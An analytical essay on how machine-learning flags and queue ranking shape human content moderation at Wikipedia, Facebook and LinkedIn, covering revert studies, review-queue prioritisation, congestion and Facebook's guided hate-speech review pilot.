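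However, some of the extra reverts on English Wikipedia may be mistakes. About 15% of all edits above the yellow threshold have problems. The edits just above it have the lowest scores, so the share with problems should be below 15%, yet in the first study's model, moderators revert about 17% of them. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different data, and moderators also revert edits for reasons other than damage. If the true jump in reverts is smaller, as Wang and Zhu's results suggest, the discrepancy disappears.

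A record of which edits moderators opened would help separate the two explanations, as would an experiment in which everyone judges the same posts but only some people see the model's label.

### Who gets reverted

Besides the flags, the Recent Changes page shows social signals, which are facts about an editor that moderators use to guess whether an edit is good. An unregistered editor appeared as an IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) instead of a username. A red username means the editor hasn't created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, and is probably new.

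These signals are informative because unregistered editors and newcomers break the rules more often. But moderators who rely on them too much will revert good edits by unfamiliar editors and miss bad ones by editors who look established. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call this overprofiling, a term based on work by the philosopher Paul de Laat. They expected flags to reduce it by pointing out damage regardless of who caused it.

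| Flag | Editors | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The gap between unregistered and registered editors falls from 8.9 points to 4.9 at the "maybe" threshold, and from 18 points to 5.7 at "likely". TeBlunthuis argues that moderators were already watching unregistered editors, so they learned more from flags on registered editors. This fits the attention account. At the "very likely" threshold, however, the flag affected unregistered editors slightly more than registered ones.

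Moderators revert unregistered editors more often when their edits are flagged, and the gap narrows only because reverts of registered editors rise faster. ORES overestimates how often unregistered editors' edits are damaging, so at any given score their edits are probably better than those of registered editors. Similar revert rates at the same score therefore don't mean that the two groups are treated equally. The flags also fall mostly on unregistered editors, who made 87% of the edits near the "likely" threshold.

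The "maybe" flag puts editors without a user page at a greater disadvantage, widening the gap between them and editors with a page from 1.6 points to 10.7. At the two higher thresholds, the researchers found no clear difference. Perhaps moderators weren't especially suspicious of a missing user page before, so there was little overprofiling to correct. Or perhaps a yellow mark and a red name together look worse than either does alone. Editors without a user page are often the newcomers whom Halfaker hoped ORES would help. Earlier research has found that newcomers are less likely to stay after a revert, especially one without a clear explanation.

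Wang and Zhu's results make the encouraging part of this less certain. They found a narrower gap between registered and unregistered editors only at the "maybe" threshold. When they divided the editions by size, the flag narrowed the gap in small ones, widened it in medium ones and had no detectable effect in large ones.

### When a third person undoes the revert

TeBlunthuis and colleagues had no expert verdicts on whether the reverts were correct, so they measured how often someone other than the original editor or the reverter undid them. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone this way fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely". They found no clear change at the "maybe" threshold, or for editors without a user page.

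They took the fall in the share of reverts that third parties undo as evidence that flags reduce wrongful reverts, but flags also increase the number of reverts. Among 1,000 unregistered edits just below the "likely" threshold, moderators revert about 335, and third parties undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above it, moderators revert about 502, and third parties undo about 14. An unregistered editor just above the threshold is therefore more likely to suffer a revert that a third party later undoes.

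Whether a revert is undone isn't a very good sign of whether it was a mistake. A newcomer's sound correction to an obscure article may stay reverted because nobody else is watching the page. Editors who might have restored an edit can also see the flag, and may side with the moderator because of it. Editors would then contest fewer reverts even if moderators made just as many mistakes. A vandal's ally also sometimes undoes a correct revert.

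The study also can't show whether Wikipedia as a whole became fairer after it adopted the flags. The researchers tried a before-and-after comparison, but revert rates varied too much over time for it to work.

They question whether moderation tools should use thresholds for flags at all, since two nearly identical edits on either side of a threshold can get very different treatment. They prefer the approach of Huggle, a Wikipedia tool that lists edits in order of likely damage, so that moderators start with the worst. A ranked list also has a cut-off where moderators stop reading, but that point depends on how much time they have, and edits just above it get no special mark.

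### What has replaced ORES

The Wikimedia Foundation has been retiring the ORES servers. *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, says that the old models now run on a newer system, Lift Wing, and that a family of models called Revert Risk is available to replace them. One of these works in every language and learns from Wikipedia's history which edits people tend to revert, so volunteers don't need to label edits.

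This makes Revert Risk easy to extend to small languages, but a reverted edit isn't always a damaging one. *Wikibench* (2024) describes an edit that removed vandalism and that the vandal kept reverting. Revert Risk correctly predicted that someone would revert the edit, and so would have flagged the person repairing the article. Also, if ORES flags caused some unnecessary reverts, a model trained on reverts from those years would learn to treat those edits as bad.

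*Wikibench* tested ORES and Revert Risk on edits that experienced Wikipedians had labeled, discussing their disagreements to reach agreed labels. ORES scored a random damaging edit above a random harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert Risk, which also wrongly flagged more harmless edits. Revert Risk's developers had reported that it beat ORES in almost all cases, but they were testing how well the models predicted reverts. The *Wikibench* set is small and contains a far higher share of damaging edits than Wikipedia does, so its results raise early doubts about Revert Risk but do not settle which model is better.

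Developers added Revert Risk to the Recent Changes filters in 2024. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* records their decision to start with a single flag for scores above 0.95, partly because separate thresholds for each wiki would be hard to maintain. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis*, the later plan for more than 150 additional Wikipedias, sets a threshold for each wiki and requires fewer than 15% false positives. If that means 15% of harmless edits, most flags could still be wrong on a wiki where only one edit in twenty has a problem. German Wikipedia's administrators wanted the filter, but its introduction there had stalled as of April 2026.

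The Foundation's designers also developed a tool that uses Revert Risk scores to revert likely damage automatically, with settings that each community controls, according to Wikimedia Design. The tool reverts edits above a community's chosen score without a moderator looking first, so there is no moderator decision for a flag to influence.

Newer research has paid more attention to bias in the models. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a vandalism detector for Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata, tests for bias against unregistered users and lists over-reliance on automated detection among its risks. But testing a model's scores can't show whether people over-rely on them. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that a biased model's flags narrowed one gap between editors and widened another, and testing the scores alone would have revealed neither effect.

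No one seems to have published a study of how Revert Risk flags change moderators' decisions. The same regression discontinuity method would work with a fixed threshold, provided researchers keep a dated record of each wiki's threshold. For the 150-wiki plan, the Foundation hypothesizes that moderators with access to a new dashboard will check more edits. Testing this would measure how much work moderators do, but not how often they are right.

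## Meta and LinkedIn: deciding what reviewers see first

Wikipedia moderators can ignore a flag and open a different edit, but reviewers at Facebook and LinkedIn have less choice because the system picks their next post. The ranking therefore largely determines which posts a human reviewer reads. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, put Facebook's volume in 2023 at 60 billion posts a month and its workforce at about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

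### From user reports to ranked queues

Facebook's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them mild or harmless. Software mainly dealt with blatant violations. In November 2020, the company began using machine learning to sort the posts awaiting human review, according to Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems*.

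Meta, Facebook's parent company, gives three factors for the ranking. Severity is how likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline. Virality is how quickly people are sharing it. The third is the likelihood that it breaks the rules at all. (This account dates from November 2024, before Meta's 2026 cuts in human review.)

Since the change, a user's report no longer guarantees that a person will look at the post. If Meta's technology can analyse a reported post, it removes the post or leaves it up without a reviewer. Other reports wait in the queue behind posts that the software ranks as more urgent. In the meantime, Meta may limit the damage by showing a suspect post to fewer people. Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers posts that its systems rate as likely to break a rule but that nobody has confirmed as violations. Meta removes them if the violation is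 confirmed.

### Four posts in a queue

Meta hasn't said exactly how it combines the three factors. The simplest way would be to multiply them, as in this invented example.

| Post | Chance it breaks the rules | Severity (1–10) | Expected views | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible call to violence, spreading fast | 20% | 10 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Suspected scam with a modest audience | 60% | 4 | 2,000 | 4,800 |
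| Threat to a classmate in a small group | 80% | 10 | 30 | 240 |
| Insult on a page that hardly anyone visits | 90% | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |

Ranking these posts by likelihood alone would reverse their order. The product is a rough estimate of the harm that a quick, correct review would prevent, so the call to violence comes first even though it is probably harmless.

This can also lead to many wrongful removals. Suppose reviewers who are right 90% of the time judge 100 posts like the first one, 20 of them bad and 80 harmless. They would remove 18 of the bad posts and 8 of the harmless ones, so nearly a third of their removals would be wrong, and the mistakes would affect posts with large audiences. A manager who judged the queue by the share of reviews that end in a removal would think it had got worse.

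Expected views also affect the result more than severity or likelihood. In the table, expected views vary by a factor of 10,000, severity by a factor of 10 and likelihood by a factor of less than 5. The threat to the classmate is as severe as anything in the queue and very likely real, but it ranks third because only 30 people are expected to see it.

Lykouris and Weng describe one remedy, a Meta measure called "integrity value", which multiplies severity by the sum of predicted future views and a constant. With a constant of 1,000 in the example, the threat scores 8,240 and the scam 7,200, so the threat moves up to second place. Choosing the constant means deciding how much a harm to one person should count when few others see it.

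Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) also account for the reviewer's time in *QUEST*, a paper about the software Facebook used to simulate its review queues. They define the value of a review as the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes, so a ten-minute video would need an expected benefit 20 times that of a 30-second post to get the same place in the queue.

They also tested a formula for monitoring viral posts, in which classifiers estimate the chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID:

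priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

If the weight for health is 4, a post with a 50% chance of being about health gets double the priority it would get from its views alone. A post with a 20% chance gets no boost, because 4 × 0.2 is less than 1. In the simulation, a weight of 4 for all three topics achieved at least half the possible gain in coverage of those topics, with only a modest loss of coverage overall. (The paper's charts use simulated data and hide the real values, so they only show the direction of such trade-offs.)

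Predicted views change as a post spreads, so Facebook's system can reorder the review queue. Predicted views also fall if Meta demotes a post. If the ranking uses the lower figure, a harmless post that Meta has wrongly demoted will move down the queue and may wait a long time for a reviewer to clear it.

### LinkedIn's shorter wait

LinkedIn has hundreds of thousands of items to review each week, and its reviewers used to take them in order of arrival. A sizable share of the items were harmless, and reviewers had to get through them before reaching any violations that arrived later, according to the company's 2023 engineering post, *Augmenting our content moderation efforts through machine learning and dynamic content prioritization*, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn’s Content Moderation*.

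LinkedIn's new system scores every item in the queue for how likely it is to break the rules. It uses XGBoost, a program that combines many simple rules learned from labelled examples, in this case reviewers' past decisions. The software decides about 10% of queued items by itself, and people review the rest, with likely violations first. LinkedIn introduced the system for feed posts and comments, and reported that the average time to catch a violation fell by about 60%. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn has also described checks on potentially viral posts, in which classifiers act as soon as a post appears, using what they can calculate about its author and content.

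LinkedIn chose the model for its queue by setting an extremely high standard of precision and taking the model with the highest recall at that standard. Social Media Today quotes LinkedIn's claim that the automatic decisions are more precise than a typical reviewer's. This may well be true, but the software decides only the items that are easiest for it to classify, so a fair comparison would need reviewers' precision on the same items.

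The 60% cut for violations also means longer waits for harmless items, because reordering a queue doesn't reduce the work in it. In a queue of 1,000 items that all take equally long to review, 200 of them violations, the average violation is around position 500 if items are in order of arrival. If ranking moves the average violation to position 200, a 60% cut, the average harmless item moves back from about 500 to about 576. This does little damage if posts stay up while they wait, but it is bad for their authors if the platform hides posts until they are reviewed.

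The average time to catch a violation presumably covers only violations that someone catches. A violation ranked so low that nobody reviews it has no catching time, so it can't raise the average. The actual wait is also unclear from the percentage, since a 60% cut could be from five days to two or from five hours to two.

### The most harmful posts or the least certain ones

LinkedIn shows reviewers the most likely violations first, but in Kivlichan and colleagues' benchmark, sending reviewers the comments the model was least sure about worked better overall. The researchers gave each comment an uncertainty score of p × (1 − p), where p is the model's estimated probability that the comment is toxic. The score is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

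The researchers compared both orders using five kinds of model, each trained in two ways, with people reviewing between 0.1% and 20% of comments. The test data included a million comments from about 50 news sites. They measured "review efficiency", the share of reviewed comments that the model would otherwise have got wrong. Reviewing by uncertainty raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

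The effect on the whole system was much smaller. The chance that the combined system ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one rose by about one percentage point, and a summary measure of precision at different levels of recall rose by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were already right on 96% to 98% of the news comments, so few errors were left to fix. If people reviewed 10,000 of a million comments and efficiency rose by 30 percentage points, they would correct 3,000 more errors, but overall accuracy would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. Still, on Wikipedia comments, changing the review order helped more than any change of model.

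The uncertainty order lost its efficiency advantage when people reviewed a large enough share of comments. These models made more false alarms than misses, so reviewers who worked far enough down the list of high scores found many errors. This happened sooner on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer. Even then, the uncertainty order gave better results for the system as a whole.

The benchmark treats all errors as equally harmful, but Meta's three factors do not. A platform could combine the two approaches by estimating how much harm a review would prevent, given what the software will do without one. In another invented example, leaving up a violating post does 100 units of harm and removing a harmless one does 20. One post is 95% likely to break the rules and another is 20% likely.

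| | 95% likely | 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of leaving it up | 95 | 20 |
| Expected harm of removing it | 1 | 16 |
| Harm a correct review prevents if only people can remove posts | 95 | 20 |
| Harm it prevents if software picks the less harmful option | 1 | 16 |

Where only people can remove posts, reviewers should see the 95% post first. If the software can remove posts too, it will take down the 95% post itself and will almost certainly be right, so the reviewer is more useful on the other post. For sites where a moderator must approve every removal, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts.

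Meta's software handles the clear cases, so uncertainty helps determine which posts reach the reviewers' queue. Expected harm then determines their order.

### What congestion does to a threshold

A busy reviewer can't start on a new post, so every post a platform adds to the queue delays others. QUEST simulates these delays by replaying historical review jobs, along with reviewers' schedules, their skills and the growth in each post's views. Facebook built it partly because live experiments were hard to interpret, since reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others.

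In one simulation, Facebook considered moving a queue to its Texas reviewers, who had 1,660 hours available. Total review work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653, so utilisation (the share of available time that reviewers spend on jobs) rose from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343.

A 3% increase in work made the wait seven times as long because posts arrive unevenly, and reviewers need spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. Here their spare time fell from 59 hours to 7. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in the system is inversely proportional to spare capacity, so this drop would make it about eight times as long, close to the simulation's result.

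Part of LinkedIn's improvement could also have come from having fewer items in the queue, though LinkedIn credits the reordering. If its reviewers had been busy 95% of the time and software then removed 10% of their work, they would be busy 85.5% of the time. Their spare capacity would nearly triple, and by the same rule waits would fall by about 65% without any reordering. The 95% is a guess, and the items that software can decide are probably quick for people too, so the real effect would be smaller.

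Under strict ranking, reviewers eligible for several queues may also never reach the lowest one. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking of three groups of queues, A, then B, then C, with a rule that gave 60% of reviews to A and C together and 40% to B. Most of the valuable jobs were in A and C. When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking did better because they spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, the 60/40 rule did better because strict ranking made the valuable jobs in C wait until B was empty.

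Lykouris and Weng model the problem mathematically. When a post arrives, their system decides whether to leave it up for now and whether to admit it to the review queue. When a reviewer becomes free, it decides which waiting post comes next. Platforms often make the first two decisions with a pair of fixed thresholds and send reviewers only the posts that score between the two.

Fixed thresholds can work poorly when the load changes. Suppose 60 borderline posts arrive every hour, reviewers can handle 30, and people view each post for 24 hours. If the thresholds admit all 60 to the review queue, it grows by 30 an hour. After a day, 720 posts are waiting, which is 24 hours of work. Reviewers who take posts in order of arrival will then reach each new post only after people have stopped viewing it. If the thresholds admit none of the 60, the reviewers have nothing to do. The system should admit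 about half, and a different share at night or when more reviewers come on shift.

Their solution is to compare the benefit of a review with the length of the queue. The system admits a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected harm per period if the software decides alone, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will view the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a fixed weight. The harm r is the smaller of the two expected harms in the example above, from leaving the post up or from removing it. If the left-hand side is 50 for one post and 20 for another, both get in when 10 similar posts are waiting, but only the first does when 30 are. So the threshold rises as the queue grows. When a reviewer is free, the system picks from the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

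Lykouris and Weng prove that, in the worst case, avoidable harm under a fixed threshold grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view, but under their rule it grows only with the square root of that time. In their simulation, reviewers could finish an average of 38 posts for every 60 that arrived, with regular periods of low staffing. Their rule came close to an ideal benchmark, and five simpler rules did much worse. However, they assume reviewers never make mistakes, and the simulated posts are random numbers, so the result supports the principle of adjusting to congestion more than any particular setting.

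### The posts that never become labels

Reviewers' decisions also train the next model, so a post that never reaches a reviewer adds no training data. Lykouris and Weng imagine a platform where half the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Videos stay in view for a much shorter time, so the system admits fewer of them for review and their queue is always shorter. Reviewers always take from the longer queue, so they never judge a video. Without labels, the model's estimate of the harm in videos stays at zero, and the platform leaves them all up.

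In a simulation of a similar case, about 38,000 videos arrived and people reviewed none of them. More data would not help, because all of it would be about text. The fix required few resources. When the system is too unsure whether a type of post is harmful on average, it sends one example to the front of the queue, and no more than one such post waits at a time.

A real classifier would learn something about videos from text, so the failure would rarely be this complete. But the same bias can affect LinkedIn's method. LinkedIn trained its models on a sample of past decisions that was representative of the review queue, not of the whole site. If a new kind of scam gets low scores and few reports, it hardly appears in the sample. LinkedIn also tested the model on queue items from another period, which can show that the model is out of date, but those items would include few of these scams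 too.

Automation may widen the gap. Unless LinkedIn has people check some of the 10% that software decides, those items supply no new human labels, and the company can't tell whether the software is still as precise as it was. A random sample of automatic decisions and unqueued posts would help with both problems, if the team weights it correctly. For example, if reviewers check a random 1,000 of a million low-scoring posts and find three violations, each represents about 1,000, so the million probably contain very roughly 3,000.

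### Voter interference reports that nobody read

Ranking by reach and likelihood can leave some victims unable to reach a human reviewer. Facebook's 2020 Civil Rights Audit describes a case where this was deliberate. In 2018 Facebook gave users an option to report "incorrect voting information", and in June 2020 it widened this to "voter interference". But Facebook only monitored these reports for overall trends. Its teams looked at a post if several users were posting the same content and many people reported it, so most reported posts never reached a reviewer.

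Facebook feared that reading every report would take reviewers away from posts more likely to break the rules. During the 2018 midterm elections, reviewers found that very few reported posts broke the voting rules, and the vast majority just expressed a different political opinion. Of the posts Facebook removed under the policy, its technology had found more than 90% before any user reported them. The company also gave more than 30 voting rights and election protection groups a direct way to flag posts, much like the priority that EU law now gives to "trusted flaggers".

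The auditors were not satisfied. They noted that Facebook had widened its policy since 2018 to cover subtler violations, and that people would invent new ways to discourage voters. They also pointed out that the 90% figure doesn't measure how much Facebook missed. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) defines this "proactive rate" as the share of violating content that algorithms find before users report it. In practice, a company can count only the violations it knows about. If Facebook removes 100 posts and its software found 90 of them first, the rate is 90%, whether Facebook missed 10 other violations or 10,000.

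Ignoring reports also raises the rate, because a report that nobody reads can't lead to a removal. From March to May 2020, Facebook removed more than 100,000 posts in the US for voter interference, and said its technology had found virtually all of them first. If Facebook was already leaving most reports unread, we would expect a figure like that however good the technology was.

The trend rule is especially weak against local false claims. A false claim that one polling station has closed may appear in a single post, reach a few hundred people and attract two reports. It could still stop some of those people from voting, and finding it after the election would be too late. According to the audit, false claims about polling places are a common form of voter suppression, and Facebook had struggled to check local claims in time.

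Users couldn't appeal either, because Facebook allowed appeals only after a formal decision on whether a post broke the rules. It treated these reports as "user feedback" and made no decision unless its own systems had also detected the post. Without a decision, the posts also couldn't go to the Oversight Board, the outside body that was due to hear appeals against Facebook's decisions.

Facebook could have read a sample of the voter interference reports, though it was probably right that reading all of them would have been a poor use of reviewers' time. An obvious way to set the sample's size is with a percentage share of reviews, like those in QUEST. If 20,000 reviews were available, a 5% share would cover 1,000 randomly chosen reports. If ten of these were violations, Facebook would know that the rate was still around 1%, and if 200 were, it would know that its evidence from 2018 was out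 of date. Each review would also produce a decision that someone could appeal.

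## Facebook's guided review: answering questions before deciding

Ranking determines which post a Facebook reviewer sees next, and the design of the review tool affects how the reviewer judges it. In the standard tool, reviewers first decided whether a post broke the rules and then answered questions about why. In 2019 Facebook tested what it called "information-first" guided review for hate speech, in which reviewers answered questions about the post before deciding whether it broke the rules.

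### Wrongly removed posts

The pilot was partly a response to complaints that Facebook kept removing posts that condemned hate speech. For example, the singer Janis Ian posted a photo of a man with a swastika tattooed on his head and urged people to speak out against a Nazi rally. Facebook removed the photo and banned her from posting, and backed down only after her fans protested, according to ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*.

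Facebook's civil rights audit of June 2019, led by the civil rights advocate Laura Murphy, describes an investigation into a sample of posts that Facebook had wrongly removed and later restored. The investigators found that the review tool sometimes didn't show a caption right next to the post, so a reviewer could see a racist image and miss the words criticising it. The investigators couldn't tell from this sample how common these errors were, because it left out wrongly removed posts that Facebook had never restored.

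Facebook promised to show context more clearly, to add a prompt about whether the user was condemning hate speech, and to cover such posts explicitly in training. Guided review was a separate and larger change because it affected every step of the decision.

### Four questions and two posts

The audits don't list the questions reviewers answered in the pilot. The decision tree below is a reconstruction based on the definition of hate speech in the 2019 audit.

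1. Does the post refer to a person or a group of people? If not, keep it.
2. Does it target them because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability? If not, keep it.
3. Does it contain an attack, meaning violent or dehumanising language, a claim that they are inferior, an expression of contempt or disgust, or a call to exclude or segregate them? If not, keep it.
4. Is the user quoting or showing the attack in order to condemn or discuss it? If so, keep it. Otherwise, remove it.

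("Keep" here means only that the post isn't hate speech. It might still break another rule.)

Suppose one user writes, "Muslims are vermin. Drive them out of town." Another user posts a photo of a wall painted with the same words, captioned, "This was on our mosque this morning. Whoever did it should be ashamed."

| Question | The attack | The photo of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person or group? | Yes, Muslims | Yes, Muslims |
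| 2. A protected characteristic? | Yes, religion | Yes, religion |
| 3. An attack? | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| 4. Condemning or discussing it? | No | Yes, in the caption |
| Decision | Remove | Keep |

Only the fourth answer differs. With the standard tool, a hurried reviewer might read the words on the wall and remove the photo. The reviewer could then truthfully give the basis for the decision as dehumanising language about a religious group, and that answer would not reveal the mistake. When the questions come first, the reviewer has to consider whether the post condemns those words before removing anything. People also tend to look for reasons that support a decision they have already made, so it probably helps to leave the decision until last.

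The tree can also let more attacks through. If a reviewer answers each question correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will get all four right for only about 89% of attacks (0.97⁴). In the other 11%, a wrong answer usually leaves the attack up. Each further exception would protect some legitimate posts but give reviewers another chance to let an attack through by mistake.

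### A successful pilot without published figures

In 2019 Facebook said reviewers found the new process easier. It committed to adopt the process for hate speech if the pilot substantially improved accuracy, and to look for other methods otherwise. In *Facebook Releases Civil Rights Audit Progress Report*, Douek (2019) expected that answering questions first would make decisions more reasoned, but thought it a bad sign that Facebook had needed outsiders to prompt such simple changes. In *A Deeper Look at Facebook's Second Update of their Civil Rights Audit* (2019), New America called on Facebook to describe the results of its pilots in its transparency report.

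The final audit of July 2020 calls the pilot successful and repeats that reviewers found the approach more intuitive and easier to apply. But it doesn't give accuracy figures or describe how Facebook compared the two tools. The auditors do state that accuracy rose in the specialist reviewer pilot, which Facebook ran in the same period. Accuracy presumably rose in the guided review pilot too, since Facebook had said it would switch only if accuracy improved and was now planning to switch, but outsiders can't tell by how much or for which posts.

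An invented example shows why the type of post matters. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 posts containing hateful language, of which 900 are attacks and 100 condemn attacks. With the old tool, they remove all the attacks but also 40 of the posts condemning them, so their accuracy is 96%. With the new tool, they wrongly remove only 20 of the posts condemning attacks but leave up 27 attacks, so accuracy falls to 95.3% even though the error that led to the pilot has halved. A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off, and whether the new tool is better depends on how bad each kind of error is.

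Facebook also clarified its guidance on posts that condemn hate speech, and reported that this raised accuracy and reduced wrongful removals. It began highlighting possible slurs in the review tool, where reviewers could click on a term to see its definition and alternative meanings. At the time of the final audit, Facebook was still planning a way to measure whether the highlights helped. Comparing accuracy before and after 2019 would mix the effects of all these changes.

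### What happened to the rollout

In July 2020 Facebook planned to use guided review for everything flagged as hate speech in North America, and then extend it to other countries and rules. This required new tools, training and workflows, and COVID-19 had reduced the number of available reviewers and Facebook's capacity to train them.

In its next official update, a progress table from November 2021, Meta (2021) marked the guided review item as "implemented". The item was only to complete the pilot, so Meta could mark it as done without giving the new tool to any other reviewers. In *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress*, published in March 2023, Austin (2023) counted 97 of the audit's 117 recommendations and actions as implemented or ongoing but did not mention guided review.

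Appeals to the Oversight Board provide some indirect evidence. In a case about a post from August 2021, Meta told the Board that reviewers mark a post as violating or non-violating and don't record their reasoning. Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*, in January 2022, that it doesn't usually ask reviewers why they consider a post non-violating.

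If most reviewers had been using guided review, Meta would have been asking them for something close to a reason before every decision. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the tool wasn't in general use by then. The tool might not have saved the answers, and the two reviewers in that case worked in the Asia-Pacific region, where the rollout might not have started. It is unclear whether Facebook ever completed the switch in North America.

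### White men, black children and female drivers

Guided review can help reviewers apply a rule, but many of the complaints about Facebook concerned the rules themselves. In 2008 its rulebook was a single page, which ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made reviewers uncomfortable. By 2013 it had grown to 15,000 words.

In June 2017 ProPublica published material from Facebook's internal training documents. One slide had a question about which of three groups the rules protected from hate speech: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men, because the rules protected a group only if every trait in its description was protected.

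| Group | Protected traits | Unprotected trait | Did the rules protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | None | Yes |
| Black children | Race | Age | No |
| Female drivers | Sex | Driving | No |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religion | Being radicalized | No |

Under this rule, Facebook removed a post by the activist Didi Delgado that called all white people racist. It left up a post in which a US congressman called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims. Reviewers who understood the rule would agree on both decisions.

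Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that such rules protect the people who need protection least. Facebook's head of policy, Monika Bickert, replied that no global policy would always produce perfect outcomes, because people around the world disagree about what is acceptable. Facebook had adopted the rule about subgroups because groups such as female drivers hadn't seemed especially sensitive and its default was to allow speech.

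Bickert had a point about global rules, but this rule was also easy to evade. Adding an unprotected trait removed the protection, so a user who wanted to insult Indians could insult Indian taxi drivers instead. After the article, Facebook made age a protected characteristic. This protected black children, but the rules still allowed attacks on poor children or Indian taxi drivers.

Reviewers didn't apply the rules consistently either, although Facebook said it audited every reviewer's work each week. Later in 2017, ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 posts on which readers thought it had made the wrong decision. Facebook admitted mistakes on 22 and defended its decisions on 19. In the other eight cases, its reviewers hadn't judged the post or it lacked the information to respond. Readers had picked out these posts because they disagreed with Facebook, so 22 out of 49 isn't an estimate of its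 usual error rate. In one inconsistent pair of decisions, Facebook removed the comment "Death to the Muslims" but left up, until ProPublica asked about it, an image with the message that the only good Muslim was a dead one.

A good decision tree might have helped reviewers treat those two posts alike, and it would also have led them all to the same answer about black children.

### Detailed rules against personal opinion

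In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) measured how much detailed rules increase agreement between annotators. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinion. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech in detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question but was given only a short definition.

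Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.20 in the group that gave opinions, 0.15 in the group with the short definition and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines. Asking people to apply a standard instead of their own views therefore improved agreement only when the standard was detailed.

High agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were right. If they had contained Facebook's rule on subgroups, careful annotators would have agreed that attacks on black children were allowed, and their kappa could have been just as high. The first group's low figure may also be useful, because a platform that wants to know how its users feel about a type of post needs to see their disagreements, which strict guidelines would hide.

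The experiment is weak evidence for guided review because Facebook's reviewers had detailed rules whichever tool they used. The increase from 0.20 to 0.78 therefore doesn't show how much putting the questions first helps. To measure that, a researcher would have to give two groups the same rules and change only the order of the steps.

### Two reviewers and a wampum belt

The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision describes what happened to an August 2021 post by an Indigenous North American artist. The post included a picture of a belt of woven shells about the abuse of Indigenous children in Canada's residential schools. The work's title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted a phrase that summed up the thinking behind such schools. The artist wrote that its "sole purpose" was to bring awareness to the story.

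One classifier rated the post as fairly unlikely to be hate speech, but another predicted that many people would see it, so the system sent it to a reviewer. The reviewer removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also judged it to be hate speech. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

The second review was probably a weak check on the first, because both reviewers had the same guidance and worked in the same region, far from the events the belt depicted. Facebook had told its auditors in 2019 that US-based teams reviewed more than 90% of hate speech from the US, yet reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region handled this post both times. Meta maintained that a reviewer didn't need to know the history because the artist's text made the purpose clear.

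The reconstructed tree would have led both reviewers to question 4, but they might still have answered it wrongly. In its internal "Known Questions" guidance, Meta told reviewers to lean towards removal if the user's intent was unclear, and warned that a clear statement of intent might not be enough. The Board found little guidance on distinguishing hate speech from posts that quote it to condemn it, and knew of none on judging intent in art.

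The Board noted that the title was in quotation marks, that the artist identified with the victims, and that people's comments showed they had understood the message. A better tree could turn these clues into smaller questions, such as whether the hateful words are a quotation and whose side the user takes. Reviewers would probably answer those more consistently than a general question about intent.

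### Five reviews of one post

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram post about insults for effeminate men. The user wrote that the aim was to reclaim the words and that they didn't condone their use as insults. Meta's rules allowed this. Five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, judged the post:

| Review | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report for nudity or sexual activity | No action |
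| 2 | Report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The user's appeal | Restored |
| 4 | Report for hate speech | Removed |
| 5 | The user's second appeal | Removal upheld |

Meta restored the post because one of its employees happened to notice the removal and asked for another review. Repeated reports make such errors more likely. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, the chance that at least one of five independent reviews will remove it is about 41%. The auditors had raised this problem in 2020, after activists described campaigns in which opponents reported everything the activists posted.

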